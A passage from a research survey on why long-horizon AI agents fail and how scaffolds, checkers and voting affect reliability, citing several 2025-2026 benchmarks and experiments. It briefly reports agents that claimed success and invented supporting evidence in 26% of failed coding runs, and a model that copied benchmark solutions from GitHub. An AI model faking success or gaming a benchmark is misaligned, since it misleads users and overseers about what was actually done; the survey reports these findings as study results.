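If an agent's false beliefs persist, they can damage more steps in a longer task. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. It measures a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so wasted actions don't count. Buying wireless headphones under a price limit takes at least eight actions. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

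As subtasks were added, agents' success fell slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp drop came after very few added subtasks in website and robot tasks, and after more in operating system and database tasks. How long a task can get before success drops sharply therefore depends on the type of task, even when the agents use the same model.

This shape differs from both curves discussed for METR's data. With a constant hazard rate, success loses the most percentage points at the start, and with a falling hazard rate the early loss is even steeper. A slow decline followed by a sharp drop means that the hazard rises with each added subtask. The two results may be compatible, because METR compares different tasks, and its longer ones are not short tasks with extra parts. When the same kind of work gets longer, the agent has more to plan and keep track of, so the hazard could well rise.

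Planning errors and forgetting also became more prominent causes of failure in longer tasks. An agent can forget information that is still in its context window. In one example, a shopping agent set a filter for new products, then put a refurbished one in the cart after a long series of pages. HORIZON counts early errors that later steps build on as a separate cause, also found mainly in long tasks. In one such case, a database agent built an early table without excluding deleted records. Every later analysis used that table, so all the results were too high.

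HORIZON also used a model to assign causes of failure. The model agreed well with one human expert on 40 runs, better than two experts agreed with each other on a set of the same size. Forty runs is a small check for a study of thousands, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact share of failures assigned to each cause.

### Gradual or sudden?

Individual runs may fail gradually even when average success drops sharply, so the timing within each run matters. Zhao and colleagues recorded it for their coding agents. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half were past recovery by about step 12. Of the failed runs with a visible sign of failure, half had shown it by about step 16.

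In 39% of the failed runs, the agent could not have recovered at any step after the decisive error. In 239 runs, about a fifth, recovery stayed possible for more than ten steps. These are judgements made in hindsight, but the spread suggests that both sudden and gradual failures are common.

Lee argues in *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) that agents fail gradually. The study uses a benchmark on which 22 models each tried 108 office and programming tasks three times. In 515 cases, a model succeeded at a task on some tries and failed on others, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference. Lee defined the usual path to success as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, then measured how closely each run matched it.

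Successful runs stayed closer to the usual path than failed ones, but the difference was not reliable halfway through, was barely detectable three quarters of the way through, and became clear only by the end. A call to a tool outside the usual set raised the chance that the next call would also be outside it by 22.7 percentage points. Lee concludes that agents drift from the path gradually, with each departure encouraging another, rather than because of a single wrong turn near the start.

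That conclusion goes further than the data. Lee compared only the names of the tools, and an agent can work from a false assumption for a long time while calling the right ones. The agent in the wrong folder wrote its files with the same commands it would have used in the right one. If most errors occur early but become visible only later, tool calls would begin to differ late, as Lee found. The self-reinforcing pattern was also almost as strong in successful runs, at 20.7 points compared with 24.7 in failed ones, and some of it may only reflect related tools being used together. A run may also wander because it has already gone wrong, which Lee partly concedes by noting that an unobserved factor could affect both the path and the outcome.

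Most plausibly, a run often goes wrong at one early step, without any sign, and the damage grows as later steps build on it. The best evidence that the model itself gradually becomes more error-prone comes from the running-sum experiment, where this happened to models that answered without reasoning.

Even an observer has trouble recognizing the early stage. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs without knowing the outcome and judge whether each had passed the point of recovery. Even when given the task's main requirements, the model identified only 29% of the runs that had passed it, and it gave a warning before that point in fewer than one in ten failures.

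In 26% of the failed coding runs, the agent claimed success and invented evidence to support the claim. In most of these cases, the fabrication began after the run could no longer be recovered. A user who read only the final message would have had no reason to look for the mistake.

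## How much depends on the model and how much on the scaffold

A better model might make fewer unchecked assumptions, and a better scaffold might expose more of them before the agent relies on them. A company with a limited budget has to decide which to work on. An experiment can separate the two effects by running several models in each of several scaffolds, on the same tasks, and measuring how much the scores change when only the model or only the scaffold changes. Comparing finished products is less informative because they usually differ in both.

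### A ranking that reverses

In this invented example, two models attempt the same tasks in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Average | 55% | 67% | 61% |

Two testers who both measured correctly would disagree about which model is better if one used only scaffold X, where model A leads by 10 points, and the other used only scaffold Y, where model B leads by 6.

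*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines the parts of such a result. The *model effect* is a model's average minus the overall average, which is +1 for A and −1 for B. The *scaffold effect* is calculated the same way and is −6 for X and +6 for Y. If these effects just added up, A would score 61 + 1 − 6, or 56%, in X. It scored 60%, and the extra 4 points are the *interaction*, which measures how well a model and scaffold suit each other. Repeating the test would also show some luck, because the same pair scores slightly differently each time.

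Squaring each effect and averaging over the four results gives 1 for the model, 36 for the scaffold and 16 for the interaction. The scaffold accounts for 68% of the variation, the interaction for 30% and the model for 2%. The model's share is small even though switching models changes the result by 6 points in one scaffold and 10 in the other, because the changes go in opposite directions and partly cancel when averaged.

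Task difficulty doesn't appear here because each score is an average over all the tasks. If the tester instead treats every attempt as a separate pass or failure, the task becomes another source of variation, usually a large one.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, an early coding agent, with the first demonstration that redesigning a model's tools can raise its score without changing the model. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks, and that leaderboards therefore attribute gains from scaffolds to models.

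Their Binding Constraint Thesis is that the variance in a model's score across scaffolds is often comparable to or larger than the variance in scores across models within a scaffold. The first variance is averaged over the models and the second over the scaffolds. The thesis applies only to tasks that need many steps, tool use and recovery from errors, and only to leading models of similar ability. An experiment that met these conditions and found more variance across models would count against it, but any one such result could be an exception, since the thesis is only about what is often the case.

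The argument behind the thesis comes from control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. Zhang and colleagues are right that the scaffold controls what information reaches the model, including whether an error is reported to it. But their claim that the response to an error doesn't improve when the model does is hard to believe, because the model still has to respond sensibly to the error message. In tests by Duan and colleagues, a newer Claude model recovered from noticeably more of its errors than an older one.

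To test the thesis, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported bugs in real software. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every task twice. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved scaffold shortened the history, offered fewer tools, put errors in a fixed format and retried failed calls. The full scaffold added a check after every step, a detector for repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state.

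| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models changed the score by 2.5 to 5. The variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models. The run records suggest that the scaffold mattered more because agents in the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or broke something that had worked. The full scaffold alerted agents to failed edits and to test commands that had tested nothing.

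The design made a result like this likely, because Zhang and colleagues picked models that scored almost the same on a coding leaderboard (44.6 to 45.4), and the minimal scaffold lacks features that most commercial products have. Scores rose by 1.5 to 9 points from the improved scaffold to the full one. The order of two models also reversed in six of the nine comparisons between scaffolds, but three of those reversals depend on gaps of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

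They cite bigger differences between scaffolds on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a scaffold shared by all the models and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the shared scaffold. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. The web company Vercel reported that the success rate on its own tasks rose from 80% to 100% after it cut an agent's tools from 15 to two.

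These entries show what can happen, but they may not be typical. Different teams built the scaffolds with different budgets, and some of the numbers come from companies describing their own products. A company that changed its scaffold and saw no difference would have had little reason to write about it.

### Large gaps in biology and web research

One of the largest gaps between scaffolds is on biological data. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang et al., 2025) tested agents on 146 problems in spatial biology, which studies where in a tissue each gene is active. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a scaffold designed for this kind of data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, solved 28.3% in the basic scaffold and 45.1% in Claude Code. Sonnet in Claude Code therefore did better than Opus in the basic scaffold, and Opus's lead over Sonnet fell from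 10 points in the basic scaffold to 3 in Claude Code.

Workman and colleagues work for LatchBio, which made the winning scaffold, and they ran it only with Opus. The scaffold's advantage was largest where specialist knowledge seems to matter most. On quality control, which includes deciding which cells have enough data to keep, Opus scored 22% with the basic scaffold, 30% with Claude Code and 56% with LatchBio's scaffold. Independent testers might find a smaller gap, but a company that knows its field can plausibly add a lot to a general model.

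Starace (2026) published the hypotheses for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before running the experiment, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Five models attempted 139 of GAIA's web research questions three times each, in three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is the standard loop, in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, the model writes a plan and then carries it out in a separate conversation. The third adds a review step, in which the same model judges progress and asks for revisions.

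Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% on the harder questions in ReAct and 84% with the reviewer. These scores leave out attempts that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's service. Counting those as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. Part of the gap may also come from the tools, because ReAct had a browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor. The planning and reviewing scaffolds had identical tools, so they are easier to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on the harder questions with the plan alone and 75% with the reviewer.

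Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the Claude models on the easy questions once crashed attempts were excluded, but not on the hard ones, where Opus, the strongest of them, gained the most. How well a scaffold worked also depended heavily on the model. On the easy questions, the plan-then-act scaffold scored 84% with Gemini but 23% with Claude Haiku 4.5, which did 23 points better in its best scaffold. All five models ran with reasoning switched off, so the gaps could differ in products that let the model reason first.

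### What newer models gain without a new scaffold

Upgrading the model can raise an agent's score almost as much as improving the scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected scores on SWE-bench Verified for mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold that gives a model little more than a command line. With this scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% and Claude Opus 4 scored 67.6%. Moving Claude 3.7 Sonnet to OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold, raised its score by 13.6 points to 66.4%, compared with the 12.1 points gained by switching to Sonnet 4 and keeping the simple scaffold.

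OpenHands also helped the newer model less, adding 5.5 points to Claude Sonnet 4 compared with 13.6 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hu and colleagues checked this pattern by running ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full coding product. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The lead was 0.6 points with the strongest DeepSeek model, although some mid-strength DeepSeek models gained more from OpenCode than the weakest one did.

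The pattern reversed on less familiar work. In ProgramBench, an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. OpenCode didn't consistently help weaker models there, while the strongest Qwen model's score rose from 42.9% to 51.7% and the strongest DeepSeek model's from 45.1% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that suppliers may have trained their models so heavily on bug fixing that the models no longer need much help with it. On open-ended tasks, a model apparently has to be good enough to use the extra tools, which fits Starace's finding that Opus gained the most on hard questions.

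The same scaffold feature can help on one task and hurt on another. When Hu and colleagues made mini-SWE-agent shorten its history automatically, the input shrank by more than half, but ProgramBench scores fell by 4 to 5 points, probably because the shortening removed requirements the agent still needed. The improved scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also shortened the history and was better at fixing bugs than the minimal one, but its other new features may explain the difference.

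Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found small differences in success between three scaffolds that programmers actually use. Two models attempted 50 command-line tasks in each:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% |

Scores differed by 0 to 8 points between two scaffolds running the same model, and by 4 to 10 points between models on the same scaffold. With only 50 tasks, each worth two points, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. For MiniMax, the 95% interval for the gap between Goose and OpenCode runs from 0 to 18 points.

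### SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), a team at Scale AI and Reflection AI, ran a much larger experiment in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They first repaired the SWE-bench Pro benchmark by fixing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, many of which had tests that checked for behavior the instructions never mentioned. They also cut off internet access, because a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub. Older SWE-bench Pro results, including the leaderboard scores that Zhang and colleagues cite, come from the unrepaired version.

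Dan and colleagues then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the 642 remaining tasks:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Differences between tasks explained 31.7% of the variation between passes and failures. The model explained 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between the two 0.36%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation between attempts at the same task.

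These scores are so close to 100% that a scaffold could improve them only slightly. Scaffolds made more difference on the benchmark's harder set of 51 tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold, but Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45 and Inkling 21 to 32, depending on the scaffold. The near-100% scores therefore understate the scaffold's effect, mostly for the weakest model.

### Why the percentages disagree

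Most of the apparent contradiction between a scaffold share of 0.29% and the Binding Constraint Thesis comes from what each study measured. Dan and colleagues measured shares of the total variance in individual passes and failures, while Zhang and colleagues compared only the averages for each pair of model and scaffold. If one scaffold passes 55% of attempts and another passes 45%, each is 5 points from the average, so the variance between scaffolds is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. The variance of individual passes and failures at a 50% success rate is 0.25, so a useful 10-point advantage explains only 1% of it.

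Applying both methods to both sets of published scores gives:

| Source of variation | Zhang: averages | Zhang: single attempts | Dan: averages | Dan: single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 87.5% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Model | 2.9% | 0.02% | 79.9% | 2.7% |
| Interaction | 9.5% | 0.1% | 11.5% | 0.4% |

The scaffold's share of the variation is tiny in both experiments when measured in single attempts. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, falls between these extremes because it analyzes average scores for each task. The task explained 52.3% of the variation in those scores, and the combination of model and scaffold explained 15.9%.

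The two experiments' results still conflict on whether the model or the scaffold matters more, mostly because of which models and scaffolds each one included. Zhang and colleagues tested three nearly equal models and included a deliberately bare scaffold, while Dan and colleagues tested three working scaffolds and included Inkling, a model clearly weaker than the other two. Without Inkling, changing the model moves the score by at most 1.9 points and changing the scaffold by at most 1.7. The share of variance attributed to the model or the scaffold therefore applies only to the line-up tested, and adding one weak model or scaffold can reverse the conclusion.

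Differences in points are easier to interpret:

| Experiment | Changing only the scaffold | Changing only the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, bug fixing | 8.5 to 13 points | 2.5 to 5 points |
| Workman and colleagues, biology, without Latch's scaffold | 10 to 17 | 3 to 10 |
| *DeltaScience*, science, selected swaps | 11 | 5 to 6 |
| Vats and Golev, command-line tasks | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
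| Dan and colleagues, bug fixing | 1 to 7.5 | 6 to 12.5 |

The choice of scaffold matters most when one option is bare or doesn't suit the work. With strong models, switching between established coding scaffolds usually changes average success by only a few points. The argument that a product is a "mere wrapper" is therefore most persuasive for coding agents, where good free scaffolds already exist, and least persuasive in specialist fields where somebody still has to build one.

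### Evidence from 22 benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked for a more general answer in 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They asked how well a ranking would hold up if the testers had used other tasks or scaffolds. For a ranking of models, their measure is:

R = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts))

Here M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T from different models doing better on different tasks, S from different models suiting different scaffolds, and E from everything else. There are t tasks and s scaffolds. A value of 1 means a perfectly repeatable ranking. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(ts), but not S/s. In the invented example at the start, M is 1 and S is 16, so with two scaffolds the value can't exceed 1 / (1 + 16/2), or 0.11, however many tasks are added.

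On the nine benchmarks with the most data, rankings of complete agents scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding more tasks would have raised the scores of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. A leaderboard can therefore be a poor guide to which model to build on, even if it works well for choosing an agent to buy.

Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks and estimated a 50% probability that lasting differences between models were larger than those between scaffolds. They estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds differed more than models in which tasks they helped with. So a company could change its scaffold and see the same average score, even though its agent now fails at some tasks customers rely on. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds and many combinations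 of model and scaffold were missing.

### Small models need more from the scaffold

With weak models, the scaffold can determine whether an agent gets anything done at all. Wang and Huang (2026) describe Mingbird, a scaffold for models small enough to run on a home computer. In 288 runs with four open models, Mingbird scored 0.886 out of 1, while three other open scaffolds scored 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With a model of about 2 billion parameters, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the best of the others scored 0.271.

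The low scores came mostly from work the agents never did. In the three other scaffolds, 53 of the 54 runs with the smallest model stopped within two minutes, although they had at least an hour and a half. Mingbird does not mark a task finished until a program has checked the files. Turning off five of its six completion-time controls lowered the score by 0.152 on tasks not used in its design. Wang and Huang built Mingbird, and the other scaffolds target much larger models, so the comparison between scaffolds favors Mingbird. The test with the controls turned off is stronger evidence because everything else stayed the same.

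### Similar success at different costs

The scaffold can change what a task costs even when it hardly changes the result. Dan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi, with a 96.0% success rate, and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with a 97.5% success rate. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold, so the saving also depends on the model. Failed runs produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as successful ones, so a scaffold that stops failing runs earlier could save money even if it solves no more tasks.

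Vats and Golev report a far larger difference. With Qwen, Goose used 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million, about 40 times as many. The Goose figure is hard to believe because it averages about 750 tokens per turn, and a scaffold normally resends its instructions and the whole record each turn. Goose probably counts tokens differently, which Vats and Golev mention as a possible cause. OpenHands and OpenCode report their totals in the same format, and they differed by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

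Caching discounts also make token counts an imperfect measure of cost. Starace estimated costs in dollars from the suppliers' prices. On the harder GAIA questions, a correct answer from Gemini cost $0.23 with the plan alone and $0.41 with the reviewer, and the plan alone was also more accurate. The most expensive combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the reviewer, cost $1.20 per correct answer. Better scaffolds need not cost much more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the full scaffold cost 10% more to run than the minimal one across the three models.

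### Consistency across scaffolds

Almost all of these experiments measure average success, and most use coding tasks, so they leave open how much an agent's reliability depends on its scaffold. Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task for each combination of model and scaffold, so they cannot tell whether a scaffold fails on the same tasks every time. Starace made three attempts per question but reported averages. The Princeton group repeated its runs and measured consistency, but used only one scaffold per benchmark. A better test would run each combination at least five times on every task and compare their pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

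Some evidence suggests that the scaffold affects how an agent fails. Vats and Golev sorted failures by type and found that the types varied more with the scaffold than with the model. When Goose failed, it usually gave up without committing to a wrong solution. OpenHands more often accepted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The difference matters to users even though the three had nearly the same success rate with Qwen, because a user can see that an agent has given up but has to check a plausible answer to discover that it is wrong.

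A scaffold can also make an agent consistent by leaving the model very little to decide. The original scaffold of ComtradeBench, a benchmark by a different Zhang and colleagues, handled retries, paged through the data, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models produced byte-identical files in it. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true data, scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

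## How far checking, voting and splitting tasks can help

A scaffold can also ask the model for the same decision several times and keep the best answer. This can make the agent more reliable than the model inside it.

Suppose the baker's agent reads a price correctly nine times out of ten. If its readings are independent, at least one of three will be correct 99.9% of the time (its pass@3). A scaffold that always selects a correct reading when there is one would therefore cut the agent's error rate from 10% to 0.1%.

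Two things do limit such an agent. The model must sometimes produce the right step, and something must recognize it.

Repeated attempts can produce a right answer far more often than voting selects one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyzed 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems by Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The attempts came from a public collection released with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). At least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer solved only about 43%, because on many problems the right answer was too rare to win the vote.

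Extra attempts also help less than a model's average success rate suggests. Llama solved a problem in 27% of attempts on average, so ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Some tasks are too hard for every available system. For example, 175 agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified all failed to fix the same 26 of its 500 bugs.

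### What a checker adds

Suppose the model gets a step wrong with probability q. A checker catches a share c of the wrong steps and accepts every right one, and the scaffold retries until the checker accepts. Each attempt is right and accepted with probability 1 − q, wrong and accepted with probability q(1 − c), or wrong and rejected with probability qc. The scaffold throws rejected attempts away, so the error rate among accepted steps is:

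q(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

If q is 5% and c is 90%, the error rate per step falls to 0.52%. Success over 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 59%. Without checking, the same gain would require a model that makes about a tenth as many errors. The scaffold makes only 1.05 attempts per step on average, but it also has to check each one.

Real checkers reject some correct steps too. If f is the share of right steps that the checker rejects, the error rate becomes:

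q(1 − c) / [(1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − c)]

| Right steps rejected (f) | Error rate after checking | Success over 100 steps | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.52% | 59% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.58% | 56% | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.04% | 35% | 2.08 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.6% | 10 |

In the last row, the checker rejects right and wrong steps equally often, so the agent makes ten attempts without becoming more reliable.

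False alarms do more harm when the scaffold can't retry. Iyengar studied a coding agent whose fixes had to pass a check by a language model. With one attempt per bug, the check cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good fixes and the agent couldn't try again. A user who would rather have no fix than a bad one might still want the check.

The formula also shows why a checker cannot make a model reliable at tasks it rarely gets right. With a checker that catches 90% of errors and raises no false alarms, a model that is right 95% of the time reaches 99.5% accuracy. A model that is right 30% of the time reaches 81%, and one that is right 1% of the time reaches only 9%, because most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. More attempts don't raise these limits.

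In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured such ceilings in programming. Models retried until a program passed a benchmark's short set of tests, and the researchers then ran a much longer set on the programs that had passed. Many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried. When bugs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. Formal proofs are an exception. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a scaffold can keep retrying without letting in errors.

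The share of errors a checker catches also depends on which model made them. Iyengar found that the short tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but its bugs are apparently subtler. A company that switches to a better model therefore has to measure again how many errors its checker catches.

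The type of error matters just as much: the search for empty cells in the baker's run catches missing prices but not wrong ones.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can replace a checker when the model is usually right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

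Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. It made about one error per thousand moves. In each call, the model received the procedure, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and returned the next move and the new positions. It did not receive the rest of the record, so it had no earlier mistakes to imitate.

The scaffold kept querying the model until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

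If each vote is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k, the paper gives the chance of completing s steps as:

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

The formula is correct under its assumptions, which are that votes are independent, that p is above one half, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the original. Every winning sequence has one such partner, so the odds in favor of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

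With 99% step accuracy, the odds are 99ᵏ to 1:

| Lead required | Odds of the right answer winning a step | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 99% |

A lead of 3 leaves an average of 1.08 wrong decisions in the whole run, so the chance of a perfect run is e⁻¹·⁰⁸, or 34%. Raising the lead to 4 takes about one extra vote per step and makes a perfect run almost certain. At GPT-4.1 mini's per-step accuracy of roughly 99.9%, a lead of 3 is enough for a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

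The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, it goes up by about one vote for every hundredfold increase in length. Voting therefore largely removes the exponential decline in pⁿ, if the assumptions hold.

They held unusually well in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where the plan was known in advance. On every other move, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise, and in between it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do the same, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out instructions for that long. A baker who asks an agent to compare suppliers has no such list of moves to give it.

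The steps were also very short, so right answers matched exactly and the scaffold could count them. Longer steps make voting expensive because two long answers rarely agree in every detail. At 99% accuracy per move, asking for 1,000 moves per call would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one.

Finally, the model's errors rarely fell on the same step. In two separate runs over 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong twice.

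Meyerson and colleagues also tried having the model divide up the problem itself. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit products right once enough votes were required. This is a step towards tasks without a known plan, though multiplication still has exact answers and an obvious way to split it.

### When the votes share a mistake

Move 10,241 in the million-step run needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published wrong answers the model mistook the first disk in one list for the top one. Two of the wrong answers gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so the scaffold counted them as separate candidates. This split the votes against the right answer, which eventually won.

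If the model had been wrong more often than right on that move, voting would have made things worse. At 40% accuracy, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning with a required lead of 3 votes, and a 16% chance with a lead of 4. Voting then makes the agent more consistent but less accurate, because it favors whichever mistake most samples share. With a lead of 3, one such move among the million would have limited the chance of a perfect run to 23%, and a trial of 10,000 moves would probably have missed it.

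In the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Many of these pairs included a long or malformed answer. Discarding such answers barely changed the average error rate, but it removed some of the shared errors, which voting can't fix.

Asking different models is only a partial remedy, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer, especially when both models were accurate or came from the same company. One pair with no publicly known connection chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

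*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question on a test of Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, a lower score than the best single model's.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with nine models from seven companies. The models judged how two sentences relate (for example, whether one contradicts the other) or which of two explanations better fits a story.

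| Test | Voters | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, since a company may not know in advance which model will be best. A vote can still do better than the average model on the panel.

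Kohli used the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r) to estimate how many independent votes the panel was equivalent to, where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the first set, r was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those.

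Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the result was similar, equivalent to about two independent votes, in a test of judging which of two chatbot replies was better, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

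A system that picks one of several models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if every model fails on a share β of questions, the system's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. Among 67 models from 21 providers, β was 5.2% on competition mathematics, 7.9% on code and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options. The mathematics figure is based on 17 problems that every model failed, a few of which may have had faulty answer keys. A system that writes a new answer from the models' attempts could in principle exceed the limit.

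Most systems don't get near that limit anyway. On a hard general-knowledge test, the best of 15 models scored 85%, while picking a correct answer whenever any of the models gave one would have scored 97%. On an easier mix of tests, Chen tried several programs that choose a model for each question, and none gained much. One of them, GPT-5 mini, read a description of every model's strengths and then sent every question to the same model.

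### Two checkers instead of one

Shared errors weaken checkers in the same way. If two checkers miss errors with probabilities a and b, and their misses have correlation r, both miss the same error with probability:

ab + r√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

This formula comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors, there are no false alarms, and the agent's own error rate is again 5%:

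| Checkers | Errors caught | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 59% |
| Two, correlation 0.3 | 96.3% | 82% |
| Two, independent | 99% | 95% |

The second checker is worth having, though it delivers much less than independence would promise. In practice it also adds its own false alarms.

Choosing the second checker from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity and found a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each checker's accuracy mattered more than who had made it.

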